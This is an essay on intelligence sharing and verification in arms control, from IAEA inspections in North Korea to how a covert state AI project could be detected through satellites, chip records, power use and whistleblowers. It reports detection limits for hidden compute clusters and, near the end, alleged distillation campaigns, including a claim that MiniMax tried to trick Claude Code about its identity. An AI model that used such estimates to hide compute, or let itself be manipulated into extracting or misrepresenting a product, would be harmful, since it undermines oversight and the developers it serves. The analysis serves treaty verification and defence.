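The United States gave the agency information about sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that might hold the missing waste, though Blix attributed it only to "a third party". In September 1992 agency officials briefly visited two suspected sites. They concluded that one was unrelated to nuclear work and dropped it. The other looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside.

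Satellite images taken while North Korea was constructing this building showed a lower storey that looked designed for nuclear waste. Landscaping had since hidden that storey. Images from that autumn showed another site being covered with earth, with its road removed and trees and shrubs planted on top. The site's layout resembled that of a waste store outside Baghdad that the agency already knew about.

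The samples alone were strong evidence that the declaration was wrong. They came from material that North Korea had handed over, so the United States could not have forged them. But they could not show where to look next. The images showed two likely sites and evidence of concealment, which made an innocent accounting error harder to believe. They also suggested a practical test, which was to look for waste. Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium, and Blix said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of it. Without the samples, though, the images would have shown little more than a state burying something at a site it called military.

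### The special inspection that North Korea refused

The agency first asked informally to take samples at the two sites. When that failed, Blix requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, using a clause that lets the agency seek access to places a state has not declared. North Korea answered that the sites were military and objected that the agency had used information from a third party. IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the agency's reply that its own analysis of the samples had cast doubt on the declaration, and that it therefore could not ignore information about the sites. Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take their samples.

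Later that month the Board met in closed session, and agency experts showed the members the satellite images. Participants in PNNL's history said the Board had never had such a presentation. The Board called on North Korea to grant access urgently, without taking a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty and accused agency officials of joining a hostile country's plot against it. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons.

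The Board had not accused North Korea of building a bomb, and it could defend this finding without the images by pointing to the mismatched samples and to North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors or hand over records. But without the images, the agency would hardly have known which two sites to ask for, so a sceptical government could accept the finding and still object that Washington had chosen where the inspectors would look.

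In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) records. North Korea did not comply, and the inspectors never took samples at the two sites. The agency had shown that the declaration was unreliable, but not how much plutonium was missing or what it was for. The 1994 freeze on North Korea's plutonium production postponed the question of what it had already made, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

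The Washington Institute, writing after North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, counted only two attempts at a special inspection, one in North Korea and the other in Romania in 1992. In Romania, the agency verified that secret plutonium experiments had taken place under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Romanians had overthrown him in 1989, and their new rulers had no reason to protect his secrets.

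### Whether better protection brings in more intelligence

Carnegie and Carson argue that states gave the IAEA more intelligence because it became better at keeping secrets. They tested this in their 2019 article and again in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of their 2020 book. They assembled new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and studied every known case of nuclear proliferation, from Algeria to Taiwan. Their replication data for the article lists the source documents, which come from the CIA's reading room, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research collections.

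The agency tightened its handling of secrets after the 1991 Gulf War, so the basic comparison is between disclosures before and after the reforms. Because much else also changed in those years, the book distinguishes American allies from other states as well, as its index shows. Washington usually has more to gain from incriminating a rival than a friend, so better protection of secrets should mostly bring in intelligence about rivals. Suppose the share of suspected programmes on which Washington gave the agency intelligence rose from 10 to 40 per cent for non-allies and from 5 to 10 per cent for allies. If the rise for allies reflects changes that affected everybody, the reforms would account for 25 points of the 30-point rise for non-allies.

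Carnegie and Carson found that stronger protection of secret evidence led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. An abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in *Carnegie & Carson* (2017), claimed fewer "nuclear-related transgressions". The published wording is safer, because the number of suspected facilities could also fall if states hid them better.

The finding about sharing is plausible, but the reforms may not have caused the increase. An obvious alternative explanation is the end of the Cold War, which the book discusses. The comparison with allies would rule out a change that increased sharing about every country alike, but not one that mostly affected rivals. For example, Moscow's former clients lost their protector at about the same time, so accusing them became less risky. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 could also have caused both the reforms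 and the increase in sharing, because it gave governments a reason to share more intelligence and to demand that the agency protect it.

Any such data are also incomplete, because some disclosures to the agency are still secret. If recent disclosures are more likely to be missing, the true increase was larger than the measured one.

The fall in suspected facilities is harder to credit to the reforms, because events that had little to do with how the IAEA stored documents contributed to it. South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other after civilian governments replaced their generals.

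The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is a second example, with a similar difficulty. In the mid-1990s the United States supported the tribunal but withheld intelligence about who had ordered the atrocities. By Carnegie and Carson's account, the tribunal then adopted rules to protect confidential material, and American intelligence helped it to indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. But the indictment came in May 1999, when NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, so the United States had a much stronger motive to share intelligence, in addition to the protection the new rules offered.

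### What each side needs from the other

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies and international inspectors have complementary strengths. States regard inspectors as legitimate and will let them onto sites, where they can confirm or disprove an allegation. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of cheating. He concludes that sharing intelligence is critical to verifying arms control, although it is controversial and creates risks for both agencies and inspectors.

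An intelligence agency that shares secret evidence mainly risks exposing its source. Even a body that never leaks has to question the accused state, and a precise question may reveal where the information came from. The inspectors risk their reputation for impartiality, which is the reason for involving them. If they repeat a false tip or seem to be working for the accuser, other governments have little reason to trust them more than the accuser.

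Sharing secret evidence also achieves little if inspectors cannot enter the suspected sites. According to the Carnegie Endowment, several governments had briefed the IAEA since the early 1990s on possible undeclared work in Iran. The United States reportedly did so nearly three months before a dissident group exposed Natanz in August 2002, but the inspectors still needed Iran to let them in.

### Selective tips and leaks

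Carnegie and Carson accept that governments can influence which states the inspectors investigate by choosing which secrets to pass on. A selective tip can still be true, and the inspectors can check it. It is harder to know what to conclude about states that nobody has informed on. Suppose the IAEA would catch 60 per cent of covert programmes run by rivals of the states with the best intelligence, but only 10 per cent of those run by their friends. If a state has a 20 per cent chance of having a programme and the agency finds nothing, that chance should fall to 9 per cent for a rival, but only to 18 per cent for a friend.

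Inspectors could reduce the bias by taking tips from governments that distrust one another, but few governments have satellites and agents good enough to find a hidden plant. The agency can now buy commercial satellite images that only a superpower could once take. These help, but they have not replaced tips, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes as apparently irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear sites. Russia has complained about the agency's reliance on other states' intelligence. Its concern about bias is valid, but it is also one of the few states that could supply more intelligence.

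*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, would openly rely on national intelligence services. The United States and China would each use their own services to maintain an independent verification effort, which would supplement a shared technical body. This should reassure those two governments because they could check for themselves, but other members would still depend on them.

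Leaks can harm the inspectors as well as the source. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, apparently from the material the IAEA was examining, that seemed to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. Physicists soon pointed out that its numbers were badly inconsistent. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) thought the graph could not add to the case against Iran, and warned that the agency's credibility would suffer seriously unless it vetted such material rigorously and handled it carefully.

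Carnegie and Carson reply that protection at the IAEA is often surprisingly robust, because a body can restrict documents to a small group, lock or encrypt them, and punish staff who leak. But these measures cannot stop a government from leaking its own documents, and the Associated Press said it got the graph from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme.

Secrecy inside an international body can also cause problems. In the National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, Tariq Rauf, a former senior IAEA official, complains that the agency was never very transparent and had become less so. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to trust the inspectors instead of the accuser. That is usually an improvement, but the accused may still be unable to answer the evidence. Iran, for example, complained that it could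 not get copies of the documents against it.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the hardest test of the arrangement. The Security Council created it in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its inspectors and gave it tips, and American U-2 aircraft flew missions for it.

Some of this worked very well. By 1995 the commission's staff had traced Iraqi purchases of tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than Iraqi hospitals could use. Israel reportedly supplied an early lead, but the commission confirmed the sales with the suppliers, which gave it evidence it could show Iraq without help from the source. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, several weeks before the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law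 brought much more to light.

Iraqi guards were also moving documents and equipment out of the inspectors' way. From about 1996 the commission carried receivers into Iraq to record the guards' radio traffic, and relied on American, British and Israeli specialists to interpret the recordings. In 1998 the United States took over much of this work. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote cameras and relays, and had used it for nearly three years to intercept Iraqi military messages without the commission's knowledge. American officials acknowledged some eavesdropping but said it was meant to help the inspectors. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied letting anyone use it to spy.

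Eavesdropping on Saddam's guards would have created a problem even if it had been done only for the inspections, because recordings that helped inspectors find files could also be used to locate headquarters for bombing. In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the security organisations that the inspectors had been studying.

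Iraq had been obstructing inspections long before the newspapers confirmed its complaints, so the spying does not explain all of its conduct. But the spying gave Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out, and embarrassed governments that had defended them. No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq for almost four years. Curveball told his story about mobile weapons factories during that period, so inspectors could not check it on the ground.

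The commission's successor tried to remove the cause. Its inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments. Blix, who led it, insisted that governments could give him intelligence but would get nothing in return beyond his reports to the Council. These rules removed an inspector's excuse that he was still his country's employee, but they could not stop him from secretly working for it.

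Tips from foreign intelligence services also let the new UN inspectors in Iraq test the accusers' claims. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, said in 2003 that his teams had found something at only three of the suggested sites they visited, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction. Although the inspectors depended on the accusers' tips, their findings were some of the best evidence against the accusation.

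### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right than the IAEA had in North Korea. Any member can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory. The accused cannot refuse, although it may insist on managed access. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a vote of three-quarters of its 41 members. Governments have accused one another of breaking the convention many times, but none has requested a challenge inspection.

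The most likely reason is that an accuser could easily lose. Inspectors may have to wait up to five days after the first notice before they can enter the buildings. They can watch what leaves the site for part of that time, but staff at a small laboratory can destroy a lot of evidence in a few days. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure of its accusation, and inspectors would find proof half the time if it were true. The inspection has only a 40 per cent chance of finding proof. If inspectors found nothing, the government should still be 67 per cent sure that it was right, but it would struggle to persuade anyone else.

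In 1993, before the convention was in force, the United States said that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had waited at sea for weeks, Saudi inspectors searched it with American advisers present and found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology, but the United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence. Chinese officials still bring up the *Yinhe* when the United States makes accusations.

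A state that requests a challenge inspection also has to explain its concern and give the information behind it, so it faces the disclosure dilemma again. It has to expect a request in return. The United States and other countries with large chemical industries and secret military laboratories would have much to protect if challenge inspections became common.

Governments have found less risky ways to involve the inspectors. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain accused Russia. It invited the convention's inspectors to Salisbury instead of requesting an inspection of a Russian laboratory. The inspectors took their own samples, and their laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. This gave other governments independent evidence of what the poison was, but not of who had made or sent it.

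The longer nobody makes a request, the more hostile the first one will look, and this has probably discouraged states from making one. Blix similarly put off the special inspection for months because he thought an informal visit would be less dramatic. The procedure may deter cheating without being used, as its defenders say, but a state planning to cheat can also see that no accuser has used it in almost thirty years.

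## What evidence a covert AI project would leave

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so inspectors have no right to enter a suspected foreign data centre. An accuser has to rely on what outsiders can observe, buy or steal. Several research groups have studied what evidence a secret AI project would leave. Most wanted to know whether governments could enforce a future agreement, but their findings apply equally to an accusation made today.

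Anyone who accuses a state of running a covert AI project is claiming that a computing cluster exists, that it is used for the alleged work, and that the state's government directs it. A cluster is a large group of chips connected so they can work on one task.

The second claim is the hardest to prove, even at a site that nobody is hiding. Google has an AI data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, has an entry for it in a public database. The entry, *Google Omaha*, names the owner and four kinds of chip the site probably uses. It puts the power supply for the computers at 237 megawatts (MW) and the computing capacity at about 199,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two. But the entry lists the user as "Google DeepMind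 (speculative)". If analysts cannot be sure which part of Google uses a declared building, they are very unlikely to be able to tell from outside what a secret tenant does in one.

Companies, researchers and militaries use the same chips, and it is hard to find out afterwards what the chips have run. Work on uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, as happened at Al Kibar, but a computation leaves only files, which the operator controls. Measurements of a cluster's power use may show whether it is training a new model or running a finished one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider such measurements too coarse to identify a prohibited type of training. More precise ways to prove what chips have run require the owner's cooperation.

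### Buildings and cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognise an AI data centre in satellite images by the combination of rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

The analysts usually start with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area, found a large patch of newly cleared land and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A covert site would not be publicly announced, so an intelligence agency would need another source for its location or would have to search a whole country.

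Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size by counting and measuring the cooling fans. At Omaha they saw seven cooling towers on one building and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They expect 80 per cent of their estimates of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1,500 MW, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

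Images mainly support the claim that a cluster exists, and they are the easiest trace to show publicly. An accuser that used a secret satellite to find a site can publish the coordinates and let others buy commercial images of it, without revealing how sharp its own images are.

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). It now covers 99 sites, and Epoch AI puts its share at 45 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. The group concentrates on large, recent sites and has not catalogued everything else, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden. But most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often put building and air-quality permits online. Outsiders have fewer such records for many other countries,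 so an accusation about a site there would be harder to check.

### How small a site satellites can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can find most data centres above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

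| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study that missed some Chinese and company-owned sites, so they are probably too low, at least for the largest ones.

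Cooling equipment can be much stronger evidence of a large AI cluster than of a small one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If every AI site of this size had one, finding a tower on a small building would multiply the odds that it is an AI site by about 33. For the smallest clusters in the table, the equipment to look for is packaged air conditioning, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Even if every small AI site had it, seeing it would multiply the odds by only 2.3.

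The 10 MW threshold is based on one open analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. The sample seems to have included only four smaller facilities, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. If so, it had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that open researchers lack.

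There are exceptions above the threshold too. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

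Satellites can detect signs of a data centre's heat but not its computing capacity, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, has the computing capacity of about 1,200 H100 chips per megawatt. At that rate, a 10 MW site, which is just large enough for satellites to find, has the capacity of 12,000 H100s. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha in 2028 works out at about 2,300 per megawatt, which would raise the capacity of a 10 MW site to 23,000.

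### Power records

Electricity records can show that a building draws a large, steady load, as a busy AI cluster does, but aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Most data centres are not for AI either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cited an estimate that other computing used more than 80 per cent of data centres' power, a share that has probably fallen since. They calculated that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and thought this too little to reveal a secret site.

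A power record therefore supports only the first claim, and only weakly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments could share it more easily. That is reasonable for records that a state hands over under a treaty, but if the accuser's hackers copied them from a foreign power company, the accuser could lose its access by publishing them.

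### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Suppose an intelligence agency screens 10,000 sites, one of which houses a covert project. Its method flags a covert site 90 per cent of the time and an innocent site 1 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but 10,000 is the low end of the estimated number of data centres above 0.1 MW.

The method will flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent sites, and probably the covert one too. Each flagged site therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the covert one (0.9 divided by 100.9). Yet an official could truthfully say that the method classifies 99 per cent of sites correctly, and could publish a genuine photograph of a flagged building with large chillers and no company sign. Most listeners would then greatly overestimate the chance that the building is the covert site.

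Large sites are easier to screen because there are fewer of them. With 500 candidates the same method would raise only about five false alarms, and a flagged site would have a 15 per cent chance of being the covert one.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from the first's. If the two checks had the same error rates and were independent, a site among the original 10,000 that failed both would have a 45 per cent chance of being the covert one. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, but a cryptocurrency mine can fail both checks because it has heavy cooling equipment and draws steady power. If half the innocent sites flagged in the images also failed the power check, a site that failed both would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of being the covert one, up from 0.9 per cent after the first check. A record of who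 bought AI chips would be a better second check, because cryptocurrency miners seldom buy them.

### Chips and their owners

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Analysts can therefore estimate how many chips exist and then try to establish who has them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because small sites may matter too. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

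Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China without naming the companies, and the rest belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they take as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

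This limit applies only to a project that uses untraced chips. A government could also run a secret project on chips with a known owner, by renting them or ordering the owner to set some aside. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes the group's estimates of use, but these cover only five American-owned developers and rely partly on what those developers disclose, so they would not reveal a customer that wanted to stay secret.

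A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American group that drafted the proposed superintelligence treaty, has guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even under such a treaty. He said nobody knows the real number, and the range is too wide to support firm conclusions. The low figure is roughly the smallest amount that satellites can detect in a single building, and the high figure is a third of the capacity of Colossus 2.

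Chip records support the claim that a cluster exists, because a buyer of 50,000 AI chips presumably intends to use them. If the buyer is a ministry or a military laboratory, the records are also some evidence that the state directs the project. An accuser can publish company accounts and customs data. But if the chips were sold through middlemen, the accuser may have learned of the sale from one of them, and publishing that evidence would expose the source. Even complete sales records would not show what the cluster is for, which is part of the difficulty with the American accusations against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

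### Money and government direction

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre, including its chips, costs about $38 billion per 1,000 MW of power supplied for computing. At that rate, a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million and a 100 MW site $3.8 billion. A large state could fit $380 million into its defence budget without attracting much notice, but $3.8 billion would be harder to hide, at least if the state publishes detailed accounts.

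Auditors can also compare what an organisation spends with what it says it does. Baker and colleagues say it would be suspicious if an AI company claimed to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, because few companies have reason to do that. But they rate such checks as supplementary, since people can forge accounts and unusual spending may have an honest explanation.

Payments can be evidence of who directs a project. If a defence ministry pays for a cluster through a company with no other customers, it very probably controls what the cluster does. An ordinary contract is much weaker evidence. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but these didn't show that it was directing everything in their data centres. A legal power to give orders is also weak evidence. China's 2017 intelligence law requires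 organisations to support state intelligence work, but it applies to every Chinese company, including any that officials have never asked for help.

Governments can publish procurement notices and company registers without harming a source. Bank records and details of secret budgets usually come from informants or interception, so the agencies that obtain them will want to keep them secret.

### Staff, whistleblowers and intercepts

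People who work on a project may know all three things that an accuser has to prove. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for some earlier models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers used different rules for whom to list, and the lists probably leave out many people, such as those who built and maintained the data centres.

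If each of 300 people on a secret project independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent. With 30 people it would be 14 per cent. Real employees do not decide independently, because the same vetting, loyalty or fear of prison affects all of them, so the true chances could be much lower.

Outsiders can sometimes notice that specialists have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that research on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but the same reasoning would work badly for AI today, because companies already keep many of their methods secret from competitors. A researcher who stops publishing has most likely taken a job at such a company. Hiring patterns are easy to show publicly but are weak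 evidence of a covert project.

A whistleblower can say what a cluster is for, which a photograph of the building can't show. Such testimony can seem credible and still be false, as Curveball's was about Iraq's mobile factories, so an accuser needs something from the witness that others can test. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave *The Sunday Times* dozens of photographs he had taken inside it, and nuclear specialists could check his account against them. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

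An AI researcher might bring out messages, code or a copy of the model. A forger could write the messages, but would find it very hard to fake a model that did something no known model could do. Specialists could run the copy to see what the project had built, but that alone would not show who had built it or on whose orders. An accuser would also hesitate to publish a dangerous model as evidence.

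Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes protected reporting channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites an American programme for reporting financial offences, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But he is discussing what to do once an agreement has banned the research. Without one, staff on a secret government project may think their work is legal, and may be committing a crime if they talk about it.

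Intercepted communications are the best evidence of who directed a project, because they may include the order itself. They are also among the hardest evidence to show to others, and a short extract can mislead, as Powell's tapes did. An agency would learn less from intercepting data traffic between machines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site, and that little of it is visible outside.

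Baker and colleagues admit that other governments would find intelligence hard to verify. They suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. That interest is a good reason to expect each to look hard, but it is not a good reason to believe whatever they announce.

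### Research that needs few chips

A covert project that tested new ideas without training a large model would leave much less evidence. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations (better methods of building and training models) behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher considers a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". His admission deserves some extra weight because he works at MIRI, which wants a treaty that restricts such research.

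The figure counts innovations in two models but does not measure how much each one mattered. Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most important improvements have a different effect at a larger scale. Testing such ideas at that scale would require many more chips and be easier to detect. So a state could probably hide early research, but would be more likely to be discovered as it turned the results into a leading model.

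An accuser should say which stage of the project it means. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that a thorough search would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If the search finds nothing, the listener should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. If the accusation is instead about a few researchers with eight chips, and the listener starts from the same 20 per cent but the search had only a 1 per cent chance of finding them, the estimate should stay at almost 20 per cent.

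Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective means of detecting both kinds of covert work. He calls his ranking of methods informal, and nobody has tested it against a real covert AI project. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research from humans within several years. A secret project would then need fewer people, so an accuser would have fewer potential witnesses to what the project's chips were doing.

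## Accusations already made about AI on undisclosed evidence

Since 2025 American officials have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of getting banned AI chips or copying American AI models, usually without disclosing their evidence. Only one of the accusations below concerns military use, and none involves a proven weapons programme, but they are the closest real examples so far of a dispute over a covert AI project.

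The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company that gets round them breaks American rules, which China rejects, but does not break a treaty that China has signed. The table shows what the accusers claim in each case.

| Accused | Activity | Purpose | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June 2025 | Seeking banned chips, passing on user data | Helping China's military and intelligence services | The company, willingly |
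| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Training a model on banned chips | A leading AI model | The company |
| Six Chinese AI developers, September 2026 | Copying American models | Faster and cheaper development | The companies, "likely" with the government's knowledge |
| Moonshot AI, 2026 | Using illegally obtained chips through Thailand | A leading AI model, by implication | The company |
| Megaspeed, 2024 onwards | Diverting chips to China | Evading export controls | The company, whose former head allegedly informed Beijing |
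| A co-founder of Super Micro, March 2026 | Diverting servers to China | Sales to Chinese customers | Three named men |

In the public accounts of these cases, no official claims that the Chinese government ordered the chip deals or the copying.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

According to Asia Times, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official said this help went beyond letting them use models that anyone can download. The official also said that DeepSeek had given user information to the Chinese government and had tried to get Nvidia's H100 chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

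The official added that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers, a claim Reuters could not verify. Outsiders could check such records more easily than the rest of the accusation, but a mention might mean only that a military laboratory wanted a server that could run DeepSeek's free model.

Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. That answers the claim about chips but not the one about the military. DeepSeek's researchers had written that they trained their V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which would have taken about eight weeks. This doesn't conflict with an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, because a company may own many more chips than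 it uses in one training run. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, had put the number of H100s at 50,000 without giving evidence. Reuters' sources thought the number was far lower.

The claim about shell companies has some support from Singapore. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, allegedly for helping to ship Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. According to the court papers, two of them told the manufacturers Super Micro and Dell that the companies' servers would not go to unauthorised recipients, then sent them to Malaysia and possibly elsewhere. The third, Li Ming, was still on bail in late November 2026, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*. The American official spoke four months after these charges, so may have been partly repeating them.

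### The Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

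Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. In the statement Reuters quotes, the Chinese embassy complained about export controls and the politicising of trade but did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips.

The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces that might reveal its use of American chips. A company with smuggled chips would have good reason to do that. But if outsiders examined the finished model and found no such traces, the official could say DeepSeek had removed them.

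The official's anonymity is another reason for caution, since an unnamed accuser risks little damage to their reputation if the claim is false. The accusation also came during a debate in Washington over whether to let Chinese firms buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. In the same article, a former White House official used the claim to argue against exporting any AI chips to China.

The Super Micro case has since made the claim more plausible. American prosecutors say that many servers with Blackwell chips reached China in the spring of 2025. If so, a Chinese developer could have obtained them, but the charges do not show that DeepSeek did.

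### Copying American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but the dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

American companies published the first detailed figures. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts might have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but it holds the records of what the accounts did. Fox News reported that Anthropic could not say exactly how much copying Claude had improved the Chinese models, though it called the gains substantial.

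In April the White House repeated the charge in a memo, writing that the government "has information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PC Gamer. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much longer accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024.

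The agencies list which American models each company copied and which skills it wanted. They describe "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the warning signs, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once.

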